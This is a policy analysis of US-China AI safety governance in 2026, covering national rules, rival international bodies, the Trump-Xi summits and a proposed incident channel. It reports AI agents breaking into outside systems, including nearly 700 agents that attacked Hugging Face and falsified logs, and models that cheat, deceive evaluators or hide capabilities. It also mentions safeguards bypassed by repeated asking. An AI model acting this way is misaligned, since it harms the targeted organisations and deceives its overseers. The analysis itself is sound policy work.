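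The steps Anthropic took in November were a greater sacrifice, because a six-week training delay gives its competitors six weeks to catch up. Sacks had challenged Anthropic to do something of this kind. But the benefit to everyone else may be tiny. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The blogger thezvi criticises the larger strategy in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Anthropic still races towards superintelligence so that it can set a good example from the front, which encourages its competitors to race as well.

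Xiao's point about commercial rivalry applies most to the measures against China, which would weaken Anthropic's competitors without losing Anthropic any customers in China. Amodei also offers weak support for his claim that Chinese projects would run risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, replies that Amodei gives no evidence of Chinese indifference and that American companies are plainly not preventing the risks. Amodei's own essay supports Shultz's second point, since it describes models getting out of hand at OpenAI and Anthropic.

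Bauschard's main criticism is less convincing. He says Amodei warns that AI may escape human control but assumes that Chinese AI would obey the Chinese state. But the passage he quotes says that China might either lose control of its systems or keep control and use them against democracies.

### China's own warnings about loss of control

In November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). The two warnings closely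 resemble Amodei's two reasons for slowing down.

If Chinese leaders believe AI is dangerous, it is strange that they do not try to slow research on it. Hanania observes in *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?* that the Chinese state routinely uses its power against much smaller harms, such as offensive video games. The leaders may not take the danger very seriously. Or they may take it seriously but expect American companies to build dangerous AI first, and see little point in holding back Chinese companies.

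China's September answers are compatible with real concern about losing control of AI. Amodei asked China to cooperate on the pace of development while the United States cut off its supply of chips, and a government that feared losing control could still refuse those terms. The *Global Times* editorial even argued that excluding China would make loss of control more likely. Most of the known escapes in 2026 also involved American models, so Yuyuantantian reasonably asked Washington to start with its own companies.

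The *Qiushi* essay would be harder to reconcile with a lasting refusal to discuss pace. In an intelligence explosion the speed is itself the danger, because a new generation of models could arrive before anyone had finished testing the last one, though Chinese officials might think that testing and human oversight can make AI safe at any speed. A government that accepts the warning has a reason to discuss pace even if it dislikes the American who proposed it.

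The essay does not prove that the replies to Amodei were insincere, because it appeared two months after them and an article in a party journal is not a negotiating position. But none of the replies included the terms on which China would slow down, so Xiao's criticism that Beijing asks for substantive talks without publishing an agenda applies here too.

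## Safety rules at home and rival international bodies

Yuyuantantian demands that Washington first show that its safety rules bind American companies, which implies that the rules do not. Amodei similarly charges that Chinese projects would run risks that American companies are working to prevent. An American report, *Red Lines* (2026), calls advanced Chinese AI a "serious and growing threat" to national security and notes that at least seven Chinese developers release powerful models with open weights.

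The United States and China each have some binding rules on AI. The two charges are therefore wrong in their strongest form, which is that nothing binds American AI companies and that China has no restrictions comparable to American ones. But neither national government requires developers to test a new model for the dangers that both governments say they fear.

### What Chinese law requires

China's main binding rules are the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. Poe Zhao, an analyst and founder of the newsletter Hello China Tech, told The Indian Express that a company may have to complete a security assessment and file its service with the authorities before launch. After launch, it must control harmful content, protect users and label AI-generated content. Officials can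 also inspect the training data, how workers annotated it, and the algorithms.

The regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also oversees online censorship. Asia Society describes the CAC's filing system as the main clearance a generative AI service needs. No American federal agency has a similar power to keep a chatbot off the market.

However, this clearance mostly concerns what a model says rather than what it can do. To check content, an examiner asks the model questions and passes it if it answers acceptably or refuses, for example when the question is about a banned political subject. To test for dangerous capabilities, an examiner might give the model a computer network with a hidden flaw and see whether it breaks in, preferably with the model's safeguards switched off. A model that passes the first test because it has learned to refuse could still be very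 good at hacking once someone has removed its refusals.

China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that parts of what the Chinese state calls AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. An American negotiator told that China already regulates AI safety should therefore ask which kind of safety the speaker means.

There is little sign that strict content control has made Chinese models harder to misuse. In 2025, testers for China Media Project's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* got instructions for weapons and drugs from DeepSeek and Alibaba models. They used a simple trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier, before OpenAI blocked it. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute found that people could get around DeepSeek's safeguards on hacking by asking again, according to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's newsletter *AI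 Under Heaven—01*.

The Interim Measures also have a large gap. Zhao points out that publishing a model's weights may not count as providing a service to the public. A Chinese company might therefore be able to release a model for download worldwide without the clearance it would need to offer a chatbot to the public in mainland China.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

Chinese regulators recognise dangerous capabilities, but they deal with them mainly in a voluntary document, the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issues it under the CAC's guidance. The first version came out in September 2024, and the committee has updated it every September since.

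Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026, according to Arab48 (2026), two days after Amodei's call for a slowdown. It warns that models may acquire permissions or outside resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators and hide what they can do. Zhao says it also covers recursive self-improvement and escapes from test environments, and recommends that developers check safety during training. The dangers it lists are largely those Amodei described. But the framework is guidance and not legally binding, and it gives outside evaluators no right to be present during training.

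The Carnegie Endowment wrote that version 2.0 might preview technical standards and possibly regulations. So far it has led mostly to more guidance. In July 2026, TC260 issued a practice guide on using AI agents securely, and in September it issued a draft guide on developing them. Neither is a mandatory standard. China also revised its Cybersecurity Law to mention AI, but the change created no new duties for developers, according to *AI Safety in China #23* by Concordia AI, a Beijing research group.

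China can write binding rules on AI. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a regulation on AI companions that bars companies from offering children a virtual partner or family member. China's lack of similar rules on dangerous capabilities is therefore a choice, which may reflect a wish not to slow Chinese companies down, or doubt about how to write such rules for a technology that changes every few months.

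Reuters reported in July that Beijing was considering going further by restricting China's most capable models, possibly including limits on their open release, according to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*. Transformer expected Chinese companies to stop publishing the weights of their best models "rather soon", but Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

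### What Chinese developers test and publish

Only five of China's ten leading developers of foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) reported safety evaluation results with any release over the past year, according to Concordia AI's *State of AI Safety in China* (2026), as cited in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*.

SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, got a much lower figure by counting releases instead of companies. It reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, it found published safety results for 31 of them, and the companies had published results by launch for only nine.

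The 3.6% figure makes Chinese practice look worse than it probably is. SemiAnalysis counted every size and version of a model separately and did not extend a main model's results to its variants. It also excluded general statements, so DeepSeek's public statement that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks would not count without a result for a particular model. SemiAnalysis warned that companies may have run tests they did not publish. It gave no American figure for comparison, and a count of every American variant since 2021 might also produce a low percentage.

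It also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for all three main dangers: hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some but not all of their major models.

Chinese research on AI safety has grown faster than disclosure by companies. Concordia counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The widely quoted increase of about 60% comes from comparing these two single months, so part of the rise could be chance. Many of the research groups are at universities. Their papers show that Chinese scientists take the dangers seriously, but contain little information about what companies do before a release.

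China also has few independent organisations that could check the companies. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* estimates that Western donors give $250 million to $600 million a year to AI safety, while independent groups in China have almost nothing. Foreign charities can work in China only through a registered office or an approved partner, and the public security authorities supervise them. The largest safety bodies belong to the state or depend on it, and most also do other work. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, publishes about a tenth of the papers in Concordia's count but also trains its own models.

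One of these state bodies, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, offers safety tests that companies can choose to register for. It planned to run its 2026 tests in June and July, then issue certificates and publish the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

The clearest case of a Chinese company limiting a dangerous capability came in October 2026. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro to make the model less useful to criminals. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Moonshot did more than most companies do by accepting a weaker product, but the previous model had scored 33%, so the new model was still much better at hacking. Because the weights are public, a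 skilled user can also train the model on the missing material.

### Whether China would disclose an accident

OpenAI and Anthropic told the public about the July incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. Colville asks in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* whether a Chinese company would have done the same. Under rules from 2025, Chinese companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but need not tell the public. No comprehensive US federal rule requires companies to tell the public either, so the American disclosures were largely voluntary.

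Chinese companies describe some misbehaviour by their AI agents in technical papers. The agents have exploited network access they already had and, in some cases, crashed internal systems. None of the papers Colville reviewed reports an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or harming an outside organisation. This could mean that no such incident has happened or that nobody has published one.

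Z.AI published a list of software flaws that its GLM-5.3 model had found, all of which it said were already public. It later took the list down and announced that it would publish new findings through state databases, which suggests that a company may not be free to decide how it discloses them. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China draws a similar lesson from COVID-19 in *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. She expects that if a major AI incident occurred, China would not share what had happened. If she is right, a channel for sharing information about incidents might be less useful.

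### What the United States requires

US federal rules on AI used to be stricter. Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed testing and reporting requirements on AI developers, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and nothing comparable replaced it for almost a year and a half.

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It directs security agencies to develop secret tests of how well AI models can hack and to decide what score makes a model a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model may then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's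 *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing or approval. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, add that it does not specify what officials should do with the 30 days beyond determining whether a model is covered. An agency that found a serious danger could ask the company to wait but could not use the order to require it. The order also focuses on hacking, so a model that could help make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking might never be covered.

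The US government's main experts on AI testing work at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, and have only a consulting role. CAISI has agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but the agreements are voluntary and CAISI cannot block a release.

Politics has weakened CAISI further. According to Asia Society, the White House pushed out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, in April 2026, four days into the job, because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while agencies put the new order into effect. If so, Chinese officials can now see less of how Washington checks its own companies than they could in the spring.

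Some American testing is more serious than the order suggests. Since April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. No Chinese institution is known to test models under similar conditions, though a secret programme would be hard to detect.

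The word "voluntary" is also not always accurate. TechTarget notes that companies with government contracts may feel obliged to take part. Anthropic's promise to work with the government on future releases was hardly voluntary, because it was a condition of lifting the June export ban. The promise does not apply to other companies such as OpenAI and xAI.

The federal government also discourages some limits companies set for themselves. A presidential memorandum of 5 June told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict how the government uses their products.

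### State laws and companies' own rules

The binding American rules on catastrophic risk come from the states. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The state's attorney general can fine a company that breaks the law or its own published framework. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act.

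California's definition of a catastrophic risk includes damage of more than $1 billion from a single incident. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that this is consistent with the most severe category in China's plan for natural disasters. So California and China already set roughly the same threshold for a catastrophe. But the California law lets each company choose its own tests and safeguards, and the state cannot forbid a release.

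This makes the companies' safety frameworks important. They usually name dangerous capabilities and the safeguards the company will have in place before a model reaches them. A company can hold itself to a strict standard, as Anthropic did when it kept Mythos from the public, but it can also rewrite its framework. China Media Project observed in 2025 that many frontier companies had abandoned safety promises they made at international summits. Outside checks on the frameworks are still rare. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI came close this year to agreeing to stress-test each other's public models.

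Companies in the same country can differ on safety as much as the two countries do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and failed xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. The institute campaigns for stricter regulation, and its grades reward openness, so a secretive company may score worse than its precautions deserve. But xAI's failing grade is hard to reconcile with Amodei's portrayal of American companies as the careful ones.

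| Rule or arrangement | Who is bound | What they must do | When | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: Interim Measures (2023) | Companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | Complete assessments and filing where required; control data and content | Before and after launch | CAC |
| China: Framework 3.0 (2026) | Nobody | Developers are asked to check for dangerous behaviour | Throughout development and use | Nobody |
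| China: incident rules (2025) | Companies that suffer serious cybersecurity incidents | Report to the authorities | After an incident | The authorities |
| US: June 2026 order | Nobody | Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days | Before release to trusted partners | Treasury and security agencies |
| US: CAISI agreements | Nobody by law; five companies take part | Let CAISI evaluate models | Mainly before release | CAISI |
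| California: Senate Bill 53 | The largest frontier developers | Publish a framework and risk summaries; report critical incidents | At release and after an incident | State officials |
| Both: company frameworks | The company, by its own promise | Follow its own thresholds and safeguards | As the company decides | Mostly the company |

Yuyuantantian is right that federal rules on frontier safety are not binding, but California, where most of the leading American developers have their headquarters, does have binding rules. The American charge is also too broad. China restricts AI companies more than the US federal government does, and could probably block a chatbot's launch within days. But it imposes no binding duty that depends on how dangerous a model is. If serious talks require such a duty, Beijing does not meet that condition either.

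### The safety institutes that met without China

In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of an international network of government AI safety institutes. The other founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. The network was meant to develop common ways of testing models, which made it the obvious place to involve China, the other leading developer of frontier AI, but China was not a member.

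China had no such institute at the time. In February 2025, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which calls itself China's counterpart to the foreign institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that CnAISDA's main job was to represent China abroad and advise the government. The association does not test models itself, although several of its members do.

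Each side has an excuse for the lack of cooperation. American officials can say that CnAISDA has no testers to exchange results with and no clear authority. Chinese officials can answer that the association was set up partly to talk to foreign institutes, and that American officials have hardly tried. Asia Society supports the Chinese side on the last point, writing that American officials, including those from CAISI, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community even at international meetings that both attended.

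Britain's institute can test Chinese open-weight models without China's membership because it can download them. It found that every model it tested would sometimes cheat to reach a goal, wherever its developer was based. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that this kind of technical credibility will do more to govern frontier AI than competition between countries. The argument suits Chatham House, a British think tank advising Britain to invest in its own institute, but the US and China may well find it easier to believe a tester that belongs to neither of them.

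### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Since 2025 each government has also led a larger group of countries. The US-led group, Pax Silica, began in December 2025 with a nonbinding declaration on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel were among the first to join. Ten more members, including the European Union, Germany and the Netherlands, joined at a summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24.

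In November, days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the United States signed a further declaration in San Francisco with nine other members: Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. VOA reports that they promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology and to protect the ports, energy systems and networks that AI supply chains need. They also called for coordinated action against "economic coercion" and "non-market policies". The declaration is about securing the supply of AI, and the parts VOA describes do not deal with testing models or keeping them under control.

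Asked about Pax Silica, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines and forming closed, exclusive groups. When the US State Department launched the initiative, it had said the aim was to reduce "coercive dependencies" and not to isolate any one country.

That reply is only partly convincing. A country that depends on a rival for rare earths has good reason to look for other suppliers, and Pax Silica has grown quickly, so it is clearly open to some new members. Those members, which include Qatar, the Emirates and Kazakhstan, are also too varied to fit Mao's description of an ideological bloc well. But the declaration is plainly about China, even though it doesn't name it. "Non-market policies" is a standard American complaint about China, and the smuggling that worries Washington is mostly of chips bound for China.

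China's own project is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it plans to headquarter in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, Xi promoted it that autumn, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues see it as part of an attempt to build alternative institutions for governing AI. Xiao reports that some people in Washington see it as China's response to Pax Silica.

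The second interpretation has the order of events wrong, because Li proposed WAICO five months before Pax Silica existed. WAICO could still have become a response later, as the two groups grew. The first interpretation is more accurate. China is creating an organisation based on its own proposal and headquartered in its largest city, which will probably give it some extra influence over the rules.

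Chinese officials describe WAICO as a platform for countries to cooperate on innovation. Chinese scholars also make the same charge against the United States. In Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University says China will not be "folded passively" into rules that the United States defines alone, and that AI governance cannot become a closed club of a few powers. Her point about including poorer countries is fair, but China can include them without making its own companies safer, for example by offering other governments cheap models and training.

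It is unclear what WAICO will do about dangerous AI. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, written soon after Li's proposal, expected it to replace CnAISDA as China's main body for international work on AI safety. If that happens, foreign testing institutes could be dealing with diplomats from a large organisation instead of a small network of people who know how to evaluate models.

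### The United Nations

The UN is the natural place to address complaints about rival blocs, since both the United States and China belong to it. It held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, open to all 193 member states. The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, who spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and liberty. In September Trump rejected what he called a globalist scheme to control AI, and China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, criticised the division of countries into rival camps, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks.

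China has been much more supportive. It backs the UN's AI initiatives, and in Geneva one of its state institutes invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating models. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xi telling the Shanghai conference in July that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and calling for a global framework based on consensus. MIRI, an American institute that wants an international halt to superintelligence development, collected such statements to show that China is willing to coordinate.

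The statements do show willingness to talk, but supporting the UN requires very little of China. In UN consultations before the Geneva meeting, governments ranked help with building up their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. China can win support by offering that help. A framework that needs the consent of nearly 200 governments is also unlikely to put firm limits on Chinese companies soon. The United States is more candid in saying that it doesn't want such limits at all, but this lets China present itself as the responsible power almost unopposed.

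The UN has produced one body that neither rival controls, a scientific panel of 40 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel reported in July that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lag behind. It made no policy recommendations because its leaders thought doing so would politicise the evidence. The panel's mandate lasts three years, but the Global Dialogue, where governments are supposed to decide what to do with the findings, is currently mandated to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027.

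## The 2026 summits, the official AI dialogue and the incident channel

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. After the first meeting, only China formally announced a dialogue on AI. After the second, both governments announced a dialogue and an incident channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. After the third, Trump and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described further agreements, but the Chinese account of the meeting does not include them.

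### What brought the governments back to talks

MacCarthy and Schonander call Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos on 7 April 2026 the turning point for official talks. The model's ability to find unknown software flaws mattered to both countries because their companies run many of the same programs. Anyone who learns of a flaw before the software's maker does can use it to break into systems that run the software. Anthropic did not release Mythos to the public, but let selected organisations use it to repair their systems through a programme called Project Glasswing. By July the programme had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, but included no Chinese institutions.

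Bessent himself linked Mythos to the talks in a CNBC interview at the time of the Beijing summit, transcribed by Geopolitechs. He called Mythos a "step function jump" in capability, then said that the United States and China would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". This aim is awkward for China because its companies publish open-weight models.

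Mythos was probably not the only cause, since several rounds of trade negotiations had given the two governments officials who met regularly. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, citing Reuters, noted that these trade teams were now also coordinating the AI talks, whereas a diplomat had led the Chinese delegation in Geneva in 2024. They therefore expected the talks to lean towards trade and export controls.

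People on each side have attributed the talks to the other's weakness. Chinese state media and commentators claimed in July that Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand in AI, according to Asia Times (2026). In September, Trump told reporters the opposite: "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Neither explanation fits very well. China announced the dialogue first, while the United States proposed the incident channel, so each government seems to have wanted something from the other.

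### Beijing in May

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), the official fact sheet on the Beijing summit, covers Iran, Boeing aircraft, beef, poultry and rare earths but does not mention AI. Two days after the White House published it, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo gave no date, topics or participants.

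Bessent had described much the same plan on television, so China did not invent the agreement. Trump had also told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails for AI, although he thought it hard to agree on any "when we are competing with each other".

Asia Society treats the missing American announcement as an early sign that Washington was less prepared for the talks than Beijing. A simpler explanation may be that the fact sheet listed benefits for American workers, farmers and manufacturers, and a promise to discuss AI risks with a competitor would have looked out of place in it. The omission left Washington without a public commitment that anyone could hold it to.

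### New York and Washington in September

Bessent met China's vice premier for trade and finance, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the two countries had established the AI dialogue and might meet again in about two months. He also said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). He did not explain how the system would work.

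Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and this time the two official texts nearly matched. The American fact sheet, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) both announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. After Geneva each government had written its own account, so the shared wording suggests that officials negotiated these sentences in advance.

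The remaining differences are small. The Chinese text puts the next exchange "in November 2026", while the American one has "by November 2026". The White House also wrote that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's Foreign Ministry did not mention this agreement and wrote "AI" throughout, as Xinhua did again in November, so China probably does not think it agreed to change the name. The name itself is unimportant, but the discrepancy is a reason for caution about any other agreement between the leaders that only one side reports.

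Both governments wrote of the "next" exchange, which implies that they counted the New York meeting as the first. Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* instead describes the November talks as the first. If New York counts, the first official AI dialogue under Trump was part of a trade meeting led by two economic officials.

According to Yeni Safak, Bessent suggested that the dialogue could cover AI agents that nobody can control, and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. The newspaper also reports that Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone and repeated China's view that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI.

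Trump was much less enthusiastic. On the day the two governments published their texts, he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China. An incident channel requires neither slowing down nor opening up, but joint work on testing models would require some openness.

### Shenzhen in November

In a speech on 10 November, covered by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the next summit would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command".

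Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains one sentence on AI, in which Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against its risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua did not report that Trump agreed, and it mentioned neither the dialogue nor the incident channel. The White House had not released its own account when HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* appeared, so Trump and Bessent's remarks on 20 November are the main American evidence of what the leaders agreed about AI.

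Trump told a press conference that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He did not explain what the guardrails would restrict or when the two governments would negotiate them. His tone had changed since his remark about brakes in September, but the statement places no requirements on American companies.

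The same day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also reached an understanding about military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of it. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and in the other, both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

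The first commitment would apply to a single drone choosing a target, while the second would allow the drone to choose as long as a person had launched the operation. Neither version defines what counts as involvement. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a computer's recommendation is involved, but may not be exercising much judgement.

VOA points out that the understanding appears in no written statement released after the talks. Xi's sentence about human control doesn't confirm it, because he was talking about AI safety in general and had used almost the same words in the summer. By contrast, both governments published the Lima statement on nuclear weapons in identical words. Bessent's understanding would cover far more military decisions, but the evidence that China accepted it is much weaker.

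Negotiators may have sought something firmer. Shortly before the summit, Zerkalo, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that American, Chinese and Russian officials were discussing AI's role in nuclear command and control. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen. According to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), it promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought".

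A vague promise about military AI could also easily fail. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI so that it can make decisions faster than its opponents. He said that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with humans, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

### Whether the dialogue met and the channel works

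Neither government appears to have announced a formal session of the dialogue in November. Bessent had presented the Shenzhen summit as a way to advance the dialogue, and people briefed on the preparations had told Reuters to expect other talks about the misuse of AI. If officials held those talks, they have not published any results. They may have kept the September promise informally, but people outside the two governments cannot confirm it.

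The incident channel was not operating three days before the summit. VOA, citing Reuters, reported on 16 November that the two sides were still relying largely on direct contact between senior officials. Neither side appears to have announced since then that the channel has opened or who would run it.

Export controls did not dominate the talks, at least in public, although the Fudan researchers had expected them to. The American rule on renting chips abroad took effect the day Trump and Xi met, but neither Trump's opening remarks nor the Chinese account mentioned chips. The leaders plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

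Some observers think delay suits China. Kuo Yu-jen, a professor at National Sun Yat-sen University in Taiwan, said in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) that the summits had achieved Xi's goal of "dragging things out". This is plausible for trade, where China had delivered only a fraction of some promised farm purchases. It's less convincing for the incident channel, because China would also gain from quick warnings, particularly as most of the known escapes this year involved American models.

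### What an incident channel needs

A working channel needs people at each end who will answer. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The officials on duty therefore need authority to respond before their leaders have agreed on a position. They also need to understand the message. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff.

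The two governments also have to agree on what counts as an incident. Triolo suggests counting any case in which an AI agent gains unauthorised access to a website or other internet resource in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's lower threshold could allow a warning before anyone is hurt, but officials might receive so many minor reports that they stop paying attention. If only serious harm counted, they would take each report seriously but might get it too late.

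One solution would be a two-level channel, in which technical staff exchange routine notices and only the worst cases go higher. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thinks an incident affecting nuclear command and control should reach both leaders quickly. She also distinguishes accidents from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel would work better for accidents, because a government will not give warning of its own attack.

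Governments can only warn each other about incidents they know of. Triolo notes that both countries would first need to make their main AI companies report serious incidents to domestic authorities. China's cybersecurity rules and California's law already require some reports, but neither was designed to get a warning to another country within hours.

The first warning should probably be short. The other government needs to know what happened and when, whose system was responsible, whether it is still active, and how to block it. It also needs to hear that nobody ordered an attack. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the channel could help each side establish facts and intentions early in a crisis.

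After that, the government receiving the warning has to acknowledge it, and engineers on both sides have to stay in contact until the system has stopped. The governments would also need to agree in advance on how to protect what they tell each other, and Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on that agreement.

### The Hugging Face incident as a test

Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models took part in the July attack on Hugging Face during what VOA describes as a safety exercise. They falsified logs to hide their actions. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had also breached a government health data portal, so such agents have already entered another country's systems.

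If the agents had instead broken into a Chinese platform, each government would have needed information that the other had reasons to keep back.

| Who would have to tell | What the other side needs to know | Why they might hesitate |
|---|---|---|
| United States | An American company's agents did it, and no government agency sent them | This accepts responsibility, and China may not believe it |
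| United States | Which internet addresses the agents used, and when | With falsified logs, the company may not know yet |
| United States | How they got in | Chinese intelligence could use the same flaw elsewhere |
| United States | Whether any agents are still running | A wrong answer would look like a lie |
| China | Which systems they reached | This exposes weak points, perhaps in government networks |
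| China | Its own record of what the agents did | This shows American agencies how well China detects intrusions |

The company might be the first to delay. OpenAI could have feared lawsuits, or not wanted to reveal its models' hacking ability. Lim and Kok say the plans for the channel leave out private companies, although companies would be the first to know about most accidents.

The greatest difficulty would be getting China to believe the warning, because an American intelligence agency that had hacked the platform deliberately could also blame runaway agents. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an article by the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who writes that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way. A warning would be more convincing if it came before the victim had noticed anything, if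 it listed addresses that the victim could block, and if the intrusion stopped when the company said it had switched the agents off. None of this would prove that the intrusion was an accident, but it would give Chinese officials a reason to wait before responding.

Sending the information in two stages could reduce some of the hesitation. The first message could identify the agents and explain how to block them without revealing how they got in. The technical details could follow once the software's maker has fixed the flaw.

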